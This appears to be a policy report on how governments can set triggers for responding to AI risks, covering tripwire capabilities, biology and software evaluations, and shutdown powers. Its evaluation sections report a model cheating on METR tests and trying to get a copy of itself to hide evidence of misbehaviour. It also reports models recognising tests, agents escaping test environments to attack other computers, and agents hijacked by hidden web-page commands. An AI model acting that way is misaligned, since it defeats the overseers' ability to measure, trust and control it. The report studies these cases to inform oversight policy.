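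If a test fails to raise an alarm when it should, the next test may still raise it. But the alarm will then come three months late, which may be too late if the planned measure takes a long time to put in place.

In *AI Risk Agility Plans*, Leong warned of thrashing, which is repeated switching between policies in response to noisy signals. Suppose the government imposes a restriction whenever the score is 45 or more and lifts it whenever the score is below 45. If the true mean stays at 40, the government will change its policy after about 43% of tests, even though the risk has not changed.

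A response can also cause thrashing by changing the reading that prompted it. Microsoft's *Flapping in Autoscale* gives an example from software that adds or removes computers as demand varies. One computer is running at 56% of capacity, so the software adds a second. Each then runs at 28%, low enough for the software to remove one, which returns the other to 56%. The software avoids this loop by postponing the removal and checking again later. Similarly, a security rule might reduce thefts of AI models until the rule looks unnecessary. If a government then repealed the rule, the conditions that had justified it would return.

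All the remedies delay the response. One is *confirmation*, or acting only when a second reading or a second signpost agrees. If two independent scores must both reach 45, the false-alarm rate falls from 31% to about 10%, while the missed-alarm rate rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. Elastic's *Activation and recovery thresholds in the experimental alerting system (Alert mode only)* describes the same approach in software, where a rule checks a computer's workload every minute and raises an alert only after three high readings in a row. Waiting for the two extra readings adds two minutes, but it would add six months if the tests were three months apart.

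Averaging over time causes a similar delay. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions describes a draft trigger in Pacific Grove, California, that required the sea level to average more than 3 inches above a baseline for an entire year. Waiting a year would matter more for AI than it does for sea-level rise.

There is a mathematical limit to how far a clever method can avoid this delay. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound that has roughly this form for long periods of monitoring:

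delay ≥ [ln(length of monitoring) + ln(1 ÷ false-alarm probability) + smaller terms] ÷ c

The constant c is larger when each reading distinguishes the new conditions more clearly from the old. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold cut in the false-alarm probability adds the same amount to the minimum delay. That amount is larger when the tests are noisier, which is also when confirmation is most needed. In the invented example, at three months a test, it is roughly half a test (about six weeks) when the standard deviation is 10 and two tests (six months) when it is 20.

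In the earlier novice test, with models gaining 2 points a month, a second three-month test would lower the highest workable trigger from 40 to 34. If models gained 4 points a month, the trigger would fall from 20 to 8. That is below the score of novices who have only a search engine, so confirming a result by repeating the test would be impossible in practice.

Officials can avoid most of the delay by measuring a second signpost at the same time as the first. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend watching several signposts because a signal is more reliable when they agree, but they add that planners must correct for correlation. For example, two tests built from similar tasks can agree because they share the same flaw.

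Another remedy is to use *separate thresholds* for starting and stopping a measure. Datadog's *Introducing Recovery Thresholds for Metric Alerts* compares this to a thermostat, which turns the heating on at one temperature and off at another so that it does not switch every few seconds. If the government in the invented example still imposed its restriction at 45 but lifted it only when a score fell below 30, it would change policy after about 21% of tests, half as often as before. But the restriction would be in force about 66% of the time instead of 31%, even though the models were harmless throughout.

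Here the delay is in lifting the restriction, so developers and their customers bear it. That may be acceptable when a missed alarm does twenty times as much harm as a false one. The government could instead widen the gap by raising the starting threshold, but it would then miss dangerous models more often.

The last remedy is a *graded response*, in which weaker evidence triggers cheaper measures. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by how easily chance could have produced them. A signal is strong if a trend that strong would appear by chance less than 5% of the time, moderate if it would appear 5% to 15% of the time, and weak if 15% to 25%. The Delta Programme itself had not yet set numerical trigger values, and it counted any observed trend or change in frequency as a signal.

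Stephens and colleagues use an early signal to start planning and consultation, and a later trigger to start the change itself. Their early signal is five storm tides in a decade reaching a height that now has an 18% chance of occurring in any year. On the median projection, the decade that meets this condition starts in 2030, thirteen years before the decade that meets the trigger.

Graded responses can waste time if officials must complete each stage before starting the next. The plan should let officials take the strongest measure as soon as a strong signal appears, even if no weak signal came first.

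But the early stages can also save time. In the novice test, preparation reduced the lead time for compulsory testing from six months to two. If the institute starts that preparation early enough in response to a weak signal, it can run its three-month test twice and still have a workable trigger of 42 when models gain 2 points a month, compared with 40 with no preparation and only one test.

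## Which developments in AI can serve as triggers?

Unlike the officials in the invented novice test, a government writing a real plan doesn't know which score means an AI model can give serious help with a weapon. It has to decide which abilities would be dangerous, then find an observable sign that one of them is close. Much of the thinking on this comes from people who design if-then commitments.

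### The novice and the weapon

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 13 September 2024, explained the idea for newcomers. Karnofsky had worked on such commitments since 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and he credits the name to another paper.

His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. One estimate given to the US Congress is that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, though some experts would put the number lower. A model that advised as well as those people would make their knowledge available to every user.

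The "if" in the commitment is a *tripwire capability*, an ability that would make strong and possibly burdensome safeguards necessary. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

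The "then" requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice, and it must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements may not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared. Both safeguards are difficult. When Karnofsky was writing, users could persuade models to answer dangerous requests they had been trained to refuse, and anyone with the weights can remove that training.

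The commitment asks little of people who think the ability will never arrive, since they can expect to pay for little more than testing.

In the ideal test, volunteers would try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and others with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody could run that test, so Karnofsky suggests substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless germ. A human expert could play a future model and advise novices by text message, which would show where advice helps most. The cheapest option is to ask the model written questions about biology and chemistry, as most testing did in 2024.

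Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that fails an easy test is therefore unlikely to be dangerous. Once a model passes, the test can no longer rule out danger, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either.

Developers can leave room for error by acting before a model reaches the tripwire. Anthropic's policy at the time required new tests whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. Anthropic aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the level of concern, so that a model could not go from below the trigger to the level of concern between one test and the next.

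Karnofsky admits the method has serious limits. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, or a model may succeed by remembering similar problems from its training. No test can fully rule out a dangerous ability, and the risks people study today may not be the important ones. He does not expect voluntary commitments to hold when large commercial opportunities are at stake, and he thinks regulation and probably international coordination will be necessary. He also warns that dangerous abilities could arrive before the method is mature enough to contain them.

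Karnofsky has since changed his mind about part of it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that the original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which did not require unbreakable commitments. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic retreated partly because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. This objection is weaker against a government's plan, because a government can bind every developer in its territory, although it still has to worry about developers abroad.

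### Six candidate tripwires

Karnofsky followed the weapon example with a longer list, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). To qualify, an ability had to create a plausible risk to society, need safeguards that are hard to put in place, and be likely to emerge fairly soon. It also had to carry a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of losses above $100 billion.

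The damage criterion leaves out whether society could adapt after the first incidents. Early cases of AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses became very large. A government can therefore wait for incidents before responding to fraud, but not before responding to a weapon whose first use might kill thousands of people.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that someone could run within a year or so.

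| Tripwire capability | Limit eval |
|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless versions of the hardest laboratory steps |
| Raise moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt tasks that normally require leading experts |
| Raise a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Security experts use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
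| Find or exploit valuable software flaws at a dramatically higher rate | Researchers measure how many more flaws they find with the model |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper | Experiments compare the cost of changing a vote with that of ordinary campaigning |
| Do the work of a leading AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Models attempt tasks from researchers' real work, and developers track the pace of progress |

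A model that does well on a limit eval may still be harmless outside the laboratory, but no remaining practical test could show that. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act accordingly.

He calls the list a sketch, based on informal damage estimates, and thinks the case for the two hacking tripwires is weaker than the case for some of the others. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Outside experts would need to check the list before a government relied on it.

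The persuasion tripwire may be among the easier ones to measure, because researchers can run quick randomised experiments. But it is unclear how to respond when a model crosses it. Banning persuasive uses could give an advantage to whoever breaks the ban, so Karnofsky thinks the best response might be to allow such uses widely. A government could use the tripwire to trigger a review, but there is no agreed restriction for it to impose.

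People have proposed a strict limit on automated AI research without a way to tell when a system has crossed it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. The criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. For example, an engineer might accept hundreds of AI-written changes a day without reading them, and it is hard to say whether that would satisfy the rule.

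### Proof of harm and proof of ability

A trigger can be proof that AI has already caused harm or proof that it could. For biological weapons, a government might tighten its rules after an attack in which AI demonstrably helped, or after a controlled trial in which volunteers with an AI model succeed at tasks that volunteers without one cannot do.

Legislators may find it easier to agree on a trigger that requires harm to have occurred, because few people would oppose new rules after a disaster. A trigger based on what AI systems can do allows a response before any disaster, but somebody has to pay to test for a danger that may never materialize. The first response to a worrying test result can be modest, such as a larger and more realistic trial.

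Evidence of ability usually comes from capability tests, and evidence of harm from incidents or effects on society. A government can also watch inputs, such as the computing power that goes into a model.

| What the government watches | How early it gives warning | How reliable it is | How people or models could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs such as computing power | Before or during training | Poor guide to any particular danger | Build a smaller, specialised model |
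| Capability tests | Before release, if testers have access | Good for ruling out weak models, much less so for strong ones | Test half-heartedly, cheat or deliberately do badly |
| Incidents and near misses | After the danger appears, sometimes before serious harm | Good once investigators confirm the cause | Fail to report them |
| Effects in society | Usually last | Poor, because AI is one cause among many | Dispute the cause |

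Developers know how much computing power they are using before they know what the model can do. OpenAI's early policy therefore called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major advance in methods. Using computing power to decide when to test for danger is more sensible than treating it as proof of danger. A fairly small model can be dangerous if it is specialised. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that one trained on good genetic data can design toxins or new viruses that infect bacteria. An existing model can also become more capable without another large training run if its developer improves its tools or prompts.

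Near misses can give warning almost as early as tests, but a trigger based on them depends on how well they are reported. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had found these incidents by monitoring its own use of the model, and it chose to share them.

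Effects in society are useful as triggers for harms that build up from many small incidents, which Karnofsky thinks are a poor fit for if-then commitments. They are less useful for rare disasters. Cyberattacks have caused tens of billions of dollars of damage in some years, but many years have no attack on that scale. A single year's damage, whether high or low, would therefore not show whether AI had made attacks worse.

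Capability tests are therefore the most promising source of early warning of catastrophic misuse. Governments can judge how much to expect from these tests by their record in 2025 and 2026.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published approximation to Karnofsky's ideal experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and staff gave no technical instruction.

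The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded for this comparison to be good evidence that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the terms used for setting triggers, that is a missed-alarm rate of 64%. Even if the models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed it 27% of the time.

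Other results suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

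Whether these data would have set off a trigger depends on how it was worded. A government that had promised to act if a trial showed a statistically significant benefit would have done nothing, but a promise to act unless a trial could rule out a doubling of success would have required action, because the plausible range extends past two. It would also have been unclear whether the results met Karnofsky's 10% bar, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, and the tasks were simpler than a real weapons project.

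Written tests had been far more alarming. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported on a test of practical laboratory problems in virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. o3 was also available to participants in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts write the test questions in precise technical language. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

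A government that used the written test as its trigger would have acted on an ability that novices could not yet use well. But novices may get better at using AI, and the models will improve. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial was also slow. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began on 26 June 2025. Two of the companies released new models before the laboratory work had finished. If models gain 2 points a month, lengthening the invented novice test from three months to eight would lower its highest workable trigger from 40 to 30. If they gain 4 points a month, the trigger would fall from 20 to 0, a score worse than that of a novice with only a search engine.

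A public testing institute could save time by keeping a laboratory ready and giving ministers the results before publication. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might do this. According to the Hindustan Times, it has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a lab would need firm guarantees of independence to judge the models of companies supporting it.

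### One model and three time horizons

Software tests are much quicker than laboratory trials and are a natural choice for a trigger on automated AI research. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to a whole day, then estimated the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

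The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its trial submissions to uncover the tests METR would score it on. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
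|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a law had set the trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week. The model would have been below it under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under either of the others. Officials could choose the rule in advance to prevent a dispute about it after the result, but the estimate would still be unreliable. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

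METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and would not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way for experts to reason, but a law could hardly use such a judgment as a trigger, because it rests partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

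### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

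Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition. There is some evidence that they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, altered a model's reasoning about its situation. Suppressing the thought that it might be in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting the thought reduced it.

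Models do not always act safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) studied models facing hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Yet in one episode, a model noted that refusing might be the correct answer to what looked like a test, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

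Reading a model's reasoning will not always reveal when testing has affected its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model has learned about tests may make it behave more safely in them, even when it never mentions being tested.

A model that recognises a test might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. It might also hide an ability by deliberately doing poorly. Repeating the test does not solve this, because the model can recognise every repetition.

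It also makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A trigger that fires only when a model misbehaves in a test could therefore fail to fire as the danger increases.

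Developers have reasons not to declare that a trigger has been met. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for revising its policy was that burdensome consequences had given the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The obvious remedy is to let an outside body decide whether a model has reached one.

### Triggers that a government could write now

Some triggers can be set using existing science. A government could require new tests whenever a developer doubles the effective compute behind its leading model or gives an existing model substantially more powerful tools. It could also list events that would trigger a response, such as the theft of a leading model's weights, a model copying itself out of its developer's control, or a developer's withdrawal from testing. The government would have to require developers to report these events, since it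 might not otherwise learn of them.

It could write a trigger for biological weapons too, if it accepted some false alarms. A high score on a written test would start a laboratory trial. Safeguards would become compulsory unless the trial ruled out a stated benefit to novices, such as a doubling of their success rate. Because the trial could take most of a year, developers would need at least temporary safeguards while it ran. Unless the trial was considerably larger than the one in 2025, or used tasks that more novices can finish, it would rarely rule out such a benefit.

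An unreliable measurement should itself be a trigger. If the testing institute reports that it can't say whether a model is below the threshold, the developer should have to give it deeper access and more time before releasing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol would have met this condition. The rule would sometimes delay a harmless model because the tests were poor, so the first response should place little burden on the developer. But the rule would also give developers a reason to help improve the tests and remove any advantage in undermining them.

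A fixed time horizon is not yet a sound trigger for restricting automated AI research, because the same model can fall both above and below it. A rule that requires "meaningful" human approval is not sound either until someone defines "meaningful". A government could not safely relax its rules because a model behaved well in tests unless other evidence showed that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Persuasion and gradual social harms can justify a review, but the evidence does not yet support an automatic restriction.

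The newsletter Transformer argues that, given the same uncertainty, governments should make companies adopt if-then commitments and keep to them, but that it is too early to put particular commitments into law. It also warns that if legislators wait until a model crosses a tripwire, the law might take another 24 months. A government can avoid much of this problem by passing a law now that creates the duty to test and the power to respond, and leaving the trigger values to guidance that officials can revise as the tests improve.

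## What could a government do when a trigger is met, and who decides?

In the invented plan for AI, the technology minister had one month to start compulsory testing or publish reasons for refusing. That works only if the law already lets the minister order the testing. Few governments have a full set of such powers over advanced AI, and in the United States many of the important ones are still proposals.

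### From questions to shutdown

The possible responses range from mild to severe. A government can:

1. demand information, such as test results, incident reports or the amount of computing power a project uses;
2. require testing by people whom the developer does not control;
3. require security measures, so that nobody can steal the weights and the model cannot copy itself elsewhere;
4. restrict release, by delaying a model, limiting who may use it or withdrawing it from the market;
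5. halt a system that people are already using, or a training run that is still under way.

Each response needs its own trigger, because a needless demand for documents does far less damage than a needless shutdown. In the earlier example, the formula put the best trigger at a score of 45 when a missed alarm did 20 times as much harm as a false one. Suppose that trigger is for restricting release. Halting a system might prevent the same harm but do ten times as much damage when it is unnecessary, because businesses depend on the system. The ratio then falls to 2 and the best trigger rises to 53. Compared with restricting release, a demand for information might prevent only a tenth of the harm but do a fiftieth of the damage when it is unnecessary. Its ratio is 100 and its best trigger is 40. That is the average score of a harmless model, so officials would question the developers of half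 of all harmless models, which is acceptable only because needless questions do so little damage.

In early December 2026, the main Western powers over leading AI developers were roughly as follows.

| Response | European Union | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Incident reports and published safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary |
| Require testing | Yes, and the Commission can test models itself | Not yet | Voluntary |
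| Require security | Yes, for the most capable models | Developers must follow their own frameworks | Mostly voluntary |
| Restrict release | Yes | No | Export controls |
| Halt a system in use | Yes, by withdrawing it from the market | No | No dedicated power |
| Halt a training run | Doubtful | No | No dedicated power |

Demands for information are the easiest to justify, but existing reporting rules can miss important events. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), developers have to report only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Supporters of regulation want a lower threshold that would cover events like those of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic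 got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

Reporting deadlines also matter, because officials cannot respond to an event until they learn of it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the European and New York deadlines. The Californian deadlines are in the text of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces.

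| Rule | Status | Time allowed for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
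| California's new proposals | Not yet law | 48 hours for critical incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | 15 days |

Compulsory testing raises the question of who picks the tester. California recently passed laws setting up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, and the governor's new proposals would require continuous outside testing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told a state hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The proposals therefore suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which now hire their own.

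According to the sponsors of a bill in Congress, the US Department of Commerce has already used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the models' hacking abilities (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*). Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign buyers, so they are poorly suited to a model that endangers people at home. Senate negotiators have since sought to give the federal government direct power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

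A government will sometimes use a more severe response before it has finished trying milder ones. Security rules, for example, may have to come early because they can't protect a model that somebody has already stolen.

### Playbooks and a standing group

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, the November 2025 report in which CNAS called for policy agility, Egan, Michaels and Withers propose in detail how the US government could prepare such decisions. They start from the premise that the government depends on companies for its knowledge of AI. The private sector owns almost 94% of the computing power in the United States, and expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of firms. Those firms share information voluntarily, an arrangement that Egan and colleagues expect to become inadequate as the companies have more to lose from openness.

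They want the federal government to build three capacities:

- *Situational awareness* is the ability to detect new AI capabilities and risks and understand what they mean for national security and society.
- *Policy agility* is the ability to change policy quickly if a risk materialises.
- *Incident response* is the ability to contain the damage from an AI incident.

The three are meant to support one another. Officials who understand a new capability can write a narrow rule for it, and an incident can show them which rules need urgent revision. Egan and colleagues also have a political reason for preparing, because they fear that an AI disaster would cause a public backlash like the one that held back nuclear energy for decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

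Risk-agility plans could build on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but it has been described as a high-level blueprint. Many of its initiatives still lack legal authority, detailed rules or money. An agency following the plan could detect a dangerous capability and have no power to respond.

To coordinate the departments, Egan and colleagues propose a standing working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. The group would report regularly to Congress on emerging risks and possible policies, so that legislators would know about a danger before the president asked them for new powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would lead on AI risks across government. This spreads responsibility across at least three bodies,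 whereas Leong wanted one named person to answer for the whole plan.

The group's most useful product might be a set of *policy playbooks*, each listing in advance the responses, legal powers and decision-makers for a given risk scenario. Egan and colleagues recommend this kind of contingency planning so that the government can act faster. They also want officials to draft a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing, in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Officials would have to define "inadequate" in the playbook beforehand. One workable test is whether a leading developer has released a model without letting the government examine it.

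For the invented novice test, part of a playbook might look like this.

| Finding | Response | Who decides | Legal power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores 30 | Demand the developer's plans and test results | Head of the testing institute | Existing reporting law | Next quarterly review |
| A model scores 40 | Require testing before every release | Technology minister, within a month | Order already drafted | After a year, unless renewed |
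| An unreleased model scores 60 | Forbid its release | Technology minister, within two days | None: needs a new law | When the model passes a repeat test |
| Somebody steals a dangerous model | Expand disease detection and medical stockpiles | Prime minister, the same day | Existing public health law | When the health ministry judges the threat over |

The third row is the most valuable, because it exposes a missing power while there is still time to ask the legislature for it.

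American playbooks would probably draw on older emergency laws as well. The National Emergencies Act lets the president declare an emergency, but a declaration only activates powers in other laws, and Congress wrote most of those without AI in mind. The Defense Production Act gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a playbook that relies on them should give the current expiry date and name a substitute in case they lapse.

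### Being able to stop a system

An order to halt a system is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

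Under the practices, as summarised by the National Law Review, developers should build ways to quickly block or terminate an agent, and should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They should attack their own monitoring systems to find weaknesses. After an incident, they should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, and restart only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the problem. The company's own leadership decides whether to restart, and the practices are voluntary.

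The document's definitions may be more useful to a risk-agility plan. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set, written or unwritten. A "near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. A government could use either as an event trigger.

However, the definition leaves out agents that follow an attacker's instructions. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. A plan would therefore need a separate trigger for misuse, because this one would miss a hijacked agent no matter how much damage it did.

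### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China has added AI to its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

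Unlike the US government, the Chinese government also has the power to require a review of some models before release. Providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion must first register their models and pass a security assessment. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. For example, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values". A model could meet these requirements and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

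Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt if-then commitments. In the first two phases, developers would announce their thresholds and safeguards, then test their models at set intervals. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already sets similar thresholds. Its "yellow lines" call for more protection and oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to limits on further development or release. If regulators adopted such lines, they could enforce them through the assessment that providers must already pass.

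The European Union has the widest powers now in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also trigger a decision by sending the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The alert allows the Commission to investigate, but the Commission decides whether to act and which measure to use.

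Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must divide risk into tiers by capability, with at least one tier that no current model has reached. They must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier already reached. Zhang and colleagues point out that these estimates give authorities time to plan. A government with a risk-agility plan could use them as ready-made signposts, although each one is a company's forecast about itself. The Commission's powers mainly cover models on the European market, so a company that trained a dangerous model abroad and used it only internally would be much harder for it to regulate.

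In the United Kingdom, leading developers voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, published in December 2026, discusses what Andy Burnham's government can do about the risks. In a sudden crisis, ministers can use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days even if approved. The act could support a short halt to a dangerous system, but it would be a poor basis for rules on model testing that have to last for years.

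### A one-month pause at an agreed threshold

No single country can halt AI development everywhere. Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched an international response that would start once a threshold agreed in advance was met. The threshold would mark the beginning of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

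The United States would promise to pause development of the most advanced AI for one month once the threshold was reached. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on matters such as further AI development, new weapons and resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused and let others verify the pause.

A panel of leading experts would decide whether the threshold had been reached, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators. A panel can allow for a flawed test, as METR did when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model's time-horizon result was unusable. But its members can also disagree, or come under pressure from governments that would gain from an earlier or later start. One reader of the proposal worried that the panel might declare an explosion because a benchmark had been met, even though no explosion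 was happening.

Forethought argues that a fixed starting point turns a gradual change into a clear event that politicians can organise around. It also thinks the United States could pause for a month without losing its lead, if its lead is longer than that. The plan would not help if the explosion took only days or weeks, unless the pause began automatically. If the explosion took many years, ordinary politics could cope. Forethought presents the idea as unfinished work that it does not plan to pursue. No American official has a dedicated power to order such a pause.

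### Shutdown powers in California and Congress

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build a "kill switch". On 18 September 2026, after the agents' attacks, he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on both. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations, which appeared in November. Under them, the state would set minimum standards for developers and could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous system.

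According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, before issuing an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* adds the condition that the developer "cannot or will not" contain the system.

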